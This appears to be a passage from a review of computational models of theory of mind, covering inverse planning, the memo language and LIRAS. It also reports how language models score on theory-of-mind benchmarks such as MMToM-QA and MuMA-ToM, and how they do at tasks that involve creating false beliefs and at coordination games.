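The same approach applies to judgements that have little to do with movement. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled how observers predict the feelings of players in a television game where two people secretly choose whether to split a jackpot or try to steal it. Their model infers from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation, compares the outcome with what the player wanted and expected, and predicts the strength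 of 20 emotions. Caring about money alone could not explain observers' predictions. The model captures what people expect the players to feel, which may differ from what the players feel. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, applied inverse planning to people who see an authority punish someone for an unfamiliar act. Observers have to judge how wrong the act was and whether the authority is just, biased or selfish, and each judgement affects the others. After the researchers fitted the model to one study, it predicted how people's beliefs changed in two new ones, with correlations from 0.65 for selfishness to 0.90 for bias. In another study, one group believed an act was wrong and another believed it was harmless. After both groups had seen four harsh punishments for the act, they still disagreed about it and now disagreed about the authority too.

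### A programming language as a theory of mind

Researchers had to build each of these models by hand for one kind of situation. The food-truck code mixes procedures for updating beliefs with procedures for measuring walking distances and stopping people at walls. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) conclude that this code models how people think about students looking for food trucks, not theory of mind itself. Saxe and Tenenbaum are co-authors, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

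One proposal is that a theory of mind is like a programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation is like writing a program in it. An example is memo, a language that Chandra, Tenenbaum and others designed to help scientists build models of social reasoning. Memo's vocabulary includes "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses".

Suppose Zoe is looking for Ali, who has gone to one of several bars. A "wants" statement gives her goal of ending up in the same bar. If Ali has posted his location online, the programmer writes that Zoe "knows" his choice, and the program gives her the true answer. If he hasn't, the programmer uses "thinks", which creates a separate model of Ali inside Zoe's mind. That model can be wrong. If Zoe thinks Ali chose the cheapest bar but he chose the nearest, she goes to the wrong one and misses him. "Thinks" statements can also be nested, so a program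 can describe what Zoe thinks Ali thinks about her.

According to Chandra and colleagues, the theory consists of the restrictions that the memo language places on programs. For example, memo rejects a program that sends Zoe to the bar Ali is in when she doesn't know where he is, because she would have to be clairvoyant. When the researchers wrote a similar program in WebPPL, a general language for probabilistic models, it ran and predicted that the two would almost certainly meet.

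Changing the language gives a different theory of mind. The researchers describe a variant, memo-junior, that keeps "knows" and "wants" but lacks "thinks" and a related statement, "observes". They apply it to a false-belief task in which a child discovers that a sweet box contains a pencil and must say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. A memo program can represent the friend as thinking that the box contains sweets. In memo-junior, the closest available program represents the friend as knowing what is in the box, so the prediction is "a pencil", the answer three-year-olds usually give.

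This match is not strong evidence, because the researchers removed the part of the language that represents false beliefs and assumed that three-year-olds lack the same ability. Memo-junior also doesn't explain why children of that age fail the similar task about a misleading sign, which involves nobody's beliefs. It shows how a child could understand that other people have different desires before understanding that they have false beliefs, since "wants" works without "thinks". Chandra and colleagues present memo as one candidate among many and don't claim that it captures an adult's theory of mind exactly.

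Memo contains no facts about bars or food trucks, so such facts have to come from another source. As a proof of concept, the researchers gave a language model the memo manual and told it about Travis, who lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. They asked whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model listed the campuses, estimated how well driving, taking the train and flying would suit each one, and wrote a memo program. The program's answer was that he probably doesn't, since Irvine is close enough to drive to. The researchers did not compare the system's answers with people's.

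### Models written for each new scene

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LIRAS. It gives a language model that can process images the same pictures and instructions that people receive in an experiment. The language model describes the environment and its rules, lists the goals and beliefs the agent might have, and converts each picture into a list of what is where. A separate program then does the inverse planning.

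They tested LIRAS on the food trucks and on an earlier task about an astronaut who crosses different kinds of ground to collect packages. In that task, people judge how much the astronaut values each package and how hard each kind of ground is to cross. The table compares LIRAS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small Google model that it uses, and with o3, then a leading OpenAI model. In the second row, Gemini wrote the same kind of scene model but then answered the questions itself. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings.

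| Method | Food trucks: beliefs | Food trucks: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS without the inverse planning program | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

LIRAS did about as well as the hand-built BToM at inferring beliefs, but worse at inferring desires (0.75 versus 0.91 for BToM). Its success depended on the inverse planning program, because Gemini could produce a useful description of a scene and still draw poor conclusions from it.

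Ying and colleagues also tested whether the method adapts when only the words change. In a set of maze games, a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach a gem. The pictures stayed the same but the written rules varied. For example, a key might work only once or open every door of its colour. LIRAS's correlation with human judgements stayed between 0.74 and 0.79 in all five versions, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the human participants. The o3 model did equally well in four versions, but its correlation fell to 0.52 when keys were reusable. The comparison dates from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

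LIRAS removes much, but not all, of the hand-building. It works only on grids, which it reads one square at a time. The researchers had it write new code until a version ran without errors. They also had to tell it the size of the grid, which actions were possible, and rules that people usually work out for themselves, such as that agents can't walk through buildings.

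## How these ideas are used to test AI systems

LIRAS uses a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that learns by predicting text, as one part of an inverse planning system. Many researchers have asked whether a language model alone can work out what people want and believe. They usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems.

A benchmark can measure whether a system gives correct answers, whether its judgements match people's, or whether it can use theory of mind to get something done. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a woman doesn't know that someone has moved her keys. The correct prediction is that she will look for them in the old place. If people put the chance of this at 70 per cent on average, a system that puts it at 100 per cent is correct but doesn't match them. The same system might also fail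 to warn her that the keys have been moved.

### From infant experiments to language models

Tianmin Shu, Tenenbaum, Ullman and colleagues based an early benchmark, AGENT (2021), on experiments with infants. A system is given short animations of an agent pursuing a goal and rates how surprising each one is. For example, it should rate a needless detour as more surprising than a direct route.

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent GPT language models could solve standard false-belief tasks about as well as young children. He argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. Ullman replied the same month that the models failed after trivial changes to the stories in those tasks.

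*Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives an example adapted from a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. In the standard story, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves the ring to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie would look in box A. In the altered story, Natalie never leaves, so she can see Michal move the ring and should look in box B, but ChatGPT answered incorrectly.

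Shapira and colleagues concluded that language models were relying on shallow rules of thumb. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows how well such a rule can work. The researchers asked a small model what one character thinks another believes about the colour of a cup. The model scored 94 per cent when the story mentioned only one colour, which it could copy. With two colours, its score fell to 28 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between them.

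Before Kosinski's report, there was already evidence that language models were sensitive to what characters know, but not in quite the way people are. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) compared people with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Both were more likely to say that a character believed an object was in its original place if the character had not seen it move. But GPT-3's predictions could not fully explain the effect on people's answers.

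### Goals and beliefs in household videos

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaced short stories with longer everyday activities. It contains 134 simulated videos of a person looking for something at home, each with about 36 actions. Text describes the rooms and what the person does, and some questions require both the video and the text. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, while a cupcake in the microwave is mentioned only in the text.

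The researchers know each person's goal and beliefs because the simulator records them. Each of the 600 questions states or implies one of these and asks about the other, with two possible answers. For example, Elizabeth is about to open the fridge. If she wants wine, does she think there is wine inside? The better answer is yes, even if the fridge contains none. In another type of question, someone opens a cabinet and closes it without taking anything, so they probably want something that was not in it.

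The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and systems had both video and text. GPT-4V is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and BIP-ALM is the researchers' own system. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| | True beliefs | False beliefs | Goal after closing a container | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4V | 94.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 |
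| BIP-ALM | 88.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 76.7 |

GPT-4V scored far below chance on questions about false beliefs, apparently because it treated what was in the fridge as what the person thought was there. Jin and colleagues suggest that on the container questions it answered as if the person must want one of the things inside.

BIP-ALM stands for "Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models". It first converts the video and text into a single list of facts and actions, and turns each possible answer into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief. Earlier inverse planning models then had to work out the best plan under each hypothesis, which is slow in a realistic home. BIP-ALM instead gives a small language model the scene, the goal and the belief, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the action the person took. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely,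 then, leaving out a factor for how plausible each belief is:

P(H₁ | actions) / P(H₂ | actions) = product of P(action | H₁) / product of P(action | H₂)

In an invented example, the language model assigns a 30 per cent chance to Emily walking past the wine glass if she wants the cupcake, and 5 per cent if she wants the glass. Her next step is equally likely whichever she wants. The cupcake is therefore six times as likely as the glass to be her goal, a probability of about 86 per cent.

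The researchers trained BIP-ALM's language model on 1,000 more videos from the same simulator, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4V, but the method beat GPT-4 even without this training. The researchers also report that it worked on videos in which real people controlled the character in two new apartments.

Newer language models have done better, but unevenly. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, and gave them only the text. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 55.6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5, against 48.0 for GPT-4 and 82.5 for people. On false beliefs, GPT-4 had scored 12 per cent, far below chance, while the two newer models scored about 50, which is no better than guessing.

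Yi, Zhu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), and it scored 69.4 per cent overall. It answered 93.3 per cent of the belief questions correctly, slightly more than people who had only the text (91.0 per cent), but only 51.5 per cent of the goal questions, compared with 74.0 per cent for those people. Its remaining weakness was working out what someone wants from what they do, the problem inverse planning was designed to solve.

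### Interactions between two people

Each MMToM-QA video shows only one person. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 225 interactions between two people, with 900 questions about what they believe, whether they are helping or hindering each other, and what each thinks the other wants.

The same behaviour often has several explanations. Suppose John asks Mary where the beer is, she says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been helping, or she may have been trying to mislead him while wrongly thinking the beer was somewhere else. The researchers therefore include enough information about her other mental states to make one of the three answers clearly the most likely.

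Their system, LIMP, uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the video and OpenAI's GPT-4o to do the rest. GPT-4o estimates how likely each action and remark would be if the person had a particular belief, social goal and view of what the other person wants. This extends the earlier helping and hindering model to conversation. People scored 93.5 per cent, LIMP 76.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro alone 56.4 and GPT-4o alone 50.6. BIP-ALM scored 33.9 per cent, about the same as guessing, because it cannot represent one person's goals for another.

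AutoToM (2025) selects which mental variables to include for each question and adds more if the answer remains uncertain, whereas BIP-ALM and LIMP always use the variables their designers chose. According to figures that Yi and colleagues collected from earlier papers, AutoToM scored 83.0 per cent on MMToM-QA and 81.4 per cent on MuMA-ToM.

These projects grew out of work by people at CBMM, but they do not appear to be CBMM projects. Tenenbaum and Ullman co-authored MMToM-QA, which credits funding from the US defence research agency DARPA and the company Lockheed Martin. The MuMA-ToM researchers were at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Virginia, and included Isik, a former student of Poggio. Shu worked on all three projects, and on AGENT before them.

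### When a model does better than people

One systematic mistake people make about other minds is the curse of knowledge. Someone who knows where an object is tends to overestimate the chance that others will look there. In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom measured this with a harder false-belief task. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave a version of the task to OpenAI models in a paper for *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

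In one test, a model is given a story about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and goes outside. Her sister then moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. The model must give the probability that the girl will look first in each container. In some versions the model is told where the violin is now, and in others only that it has moved.

GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100 per cent in every version. GPT-4o gave it 43 per cent when it was not told where the violin was and about 77 per cent when it was told, the opposite of the human bias. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gave it between 12 and 35 per cent, often answering where the violin might be rather than where the girl would think it was.

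People in the original study gave the blue container between 59 and 71 per cent. Those who knew where the violin was rated that container 11 percentage points higher, and a further 15 points higher if that container now stood where the blue one had been. The curse of knowledge does not explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5, because even people who did not know where the violin was gave the blue container no more than 71 per cent.

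GPT-5's answers are better than people's at saying where the girl should look given what she believes, but worse as a model of how people judge the situation. This matters, for example, for a tutoring system that needs to anticipate a teacher's mistakes about what pupils know. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict the average human answer, it said 80 to 85 per cent, so it expected some error but less than people made.

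BToM would also fail to show the curse of knowledge, since nothing in it lets the observer's own knowledge distort the belief it attributes to someone else. So a system's lack of this bias is not good evidence that it has no model of other minds. Alon and colleagues point out in their introduction to the volume that cognitive scientists study biases as clues to how the mind works, while engineers usually treat them as faults to remove.

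### Using theory of mind to act

A person who understands false beliefs can also create or prevent them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this in a simple text-based world. They gave each model a set of beliefs to produce by moving objects and sending characters between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, the model could let him see her there, send him away and then move her.

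Each task also had a version in which the model read a story and answered questions about the same beliefs. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of false-belief tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |

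GPT-5 did worst of these models on the questions, but it was the best at acting and the only one to outperform the 40 human participants. The comparison with people is only approximate, because the participants did the acting tasks by clicking and dragging, and Slater and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed two easy examples.

GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, typically by about five percentage points compared with about one for people. With 120 tasks in each setting, some of this difference could be due to chance. The other characters also went wherever the model sent them, unlike real people.

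Coordination requires a different use of theory of mind. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. Each copy has a profession. For example, one might be a baker and the other a gardener, and the words might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If both know both professions, "herbs" is the sensible choice. If the baker knows the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the baker, both should choose "spade". If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", which is unrelated to either profession.

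Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when just one player knew the other's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly when neither player knew, unless it was told to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models were small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the word lists, which may have helped it. Rocca and colleagues decided in advance which word was the sensible choice, and they report no human scores to show whether people would agree.

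Most of the models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so their low scores do not show the limits of current models.

### A model of other minds or learned shortcuts?

The altered stories of 2023 are still the clearest evidence that models use shortcuts, but the models that failed on them are now old. More recently, when GPT-5 was predicting human answers to the violin task, its reasoning included research findings in about half of its attempts, such as that 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container. Those findings usually come from simpler tasks with two containers. The model can evidently draw on the literature on false beliefs, which makes success on any familiar task hard to interpret.

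A correct answer can also hide mistakes about other beliefs in the same story. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, therefore asked models to list what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The best score was 61.6 per cent on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. Models had particular trouble identifying which character had access to which facts. This score is also hard to interpret, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists after the researchers had checked its work on 21 stories, and because a model might leave out a belief that seems too obvious to mention.

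The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments on the models' internal activity. Steele and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", then stated the cup's real colour, which was different. They designed the stories so that a model could not answer correctly just by copying a colour or repeating the last one mentioned. Then they copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one story to another to see which parts controlled its answers.

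One part stored the colour and worked the same way for beliefs and reality. Another part determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or the truth, and changing that part switched the answer. The researchers found this arrangement in three families of models with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When they changed what a character had seen, the belief the model attributed to the character changed in 99 per cent of cases.

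These models must therefore do more than match a familiar story to a familiar answer. But the experiments used only a few simple sentence patterns and did not test whether the models could predict what Anna would do. Keeping belief separate from reality is a necessary but small part of theory of mind. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the internal states they found count as beliefs.

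### Why hybrid systems do better

LIMP provides some of the best evidence that inverse planning itself helps. Without the inverse planning step, its score on MuMA-ToM fell from 76.6 to 55.3 per cent. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct list of actions, it scored only 53.2 per cent, so better perception alone was not enough. They suggest that a language model is better at producing a lie for someone who wants to mislead than at recognising that someone is lying. Inverse planning uses this strength because the model only has to estimate how likely each remark would be under each hypothesis.

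Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, found a similar effect on a version of the food-truck task. Someone passes up a Chinese restaurant, finds that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. GPT-4o chose among 20 possible explanations, including that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. It gave this explanation 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 48.4 per cent when it estimated the likelihood of each action for inverse planning. But the researchers used the same kind of reasoning to choose the correct explanation, and did not compare these answers with people's.

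The opposing view is that hybrid systems do well because their designers have already solved much of the problem. Yi and colleagues built a system without inverse planning. GPT-4o translates the story into a list of actions, such as moving, opening and telling. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to track where everything is, and GPT-4o uses this record to answer the question. The system scored 88.3 per cent on MMToM-QA and 88.8 per cent on MuMA-ToM, higher than AutoToM on both. When GPT-4o had to write the rules itself, the system's scores fell to 74.9 and 78.9 per cent.

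The researchers conclude that these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow a story and keep track of events. Hybrid systems do poorly on each other's benchmarks, which suggests that the structure supplied to them matters. BIP-ALM did no better than guessing on MuMA-ToM, and LIMP scored only 55.3 per cent on MMToM-QA. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the household scenes to settings such as ancient Egypt and outer space, their larger version of BIP-ALM still scored about 80 per cent. The supplied structure seems to fit a type of question rather than a particular setting.

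But the program by Yi and colleagues records what each character has seen and heard as well as the state of the physical world, and BToM treats what characters perceive as part of theory of mind. By supplying this information, the researchers removed some of the social reasoning from the task along with the bookkeeping. They also examined 40 of the system's remaining errors and attributed 27 to mistakes in reasoning about beliefs or alternative possibilities. In one, Karen sees some chips in the microwave and leaves them there, and GPT-4o infers that she was looking for chips.
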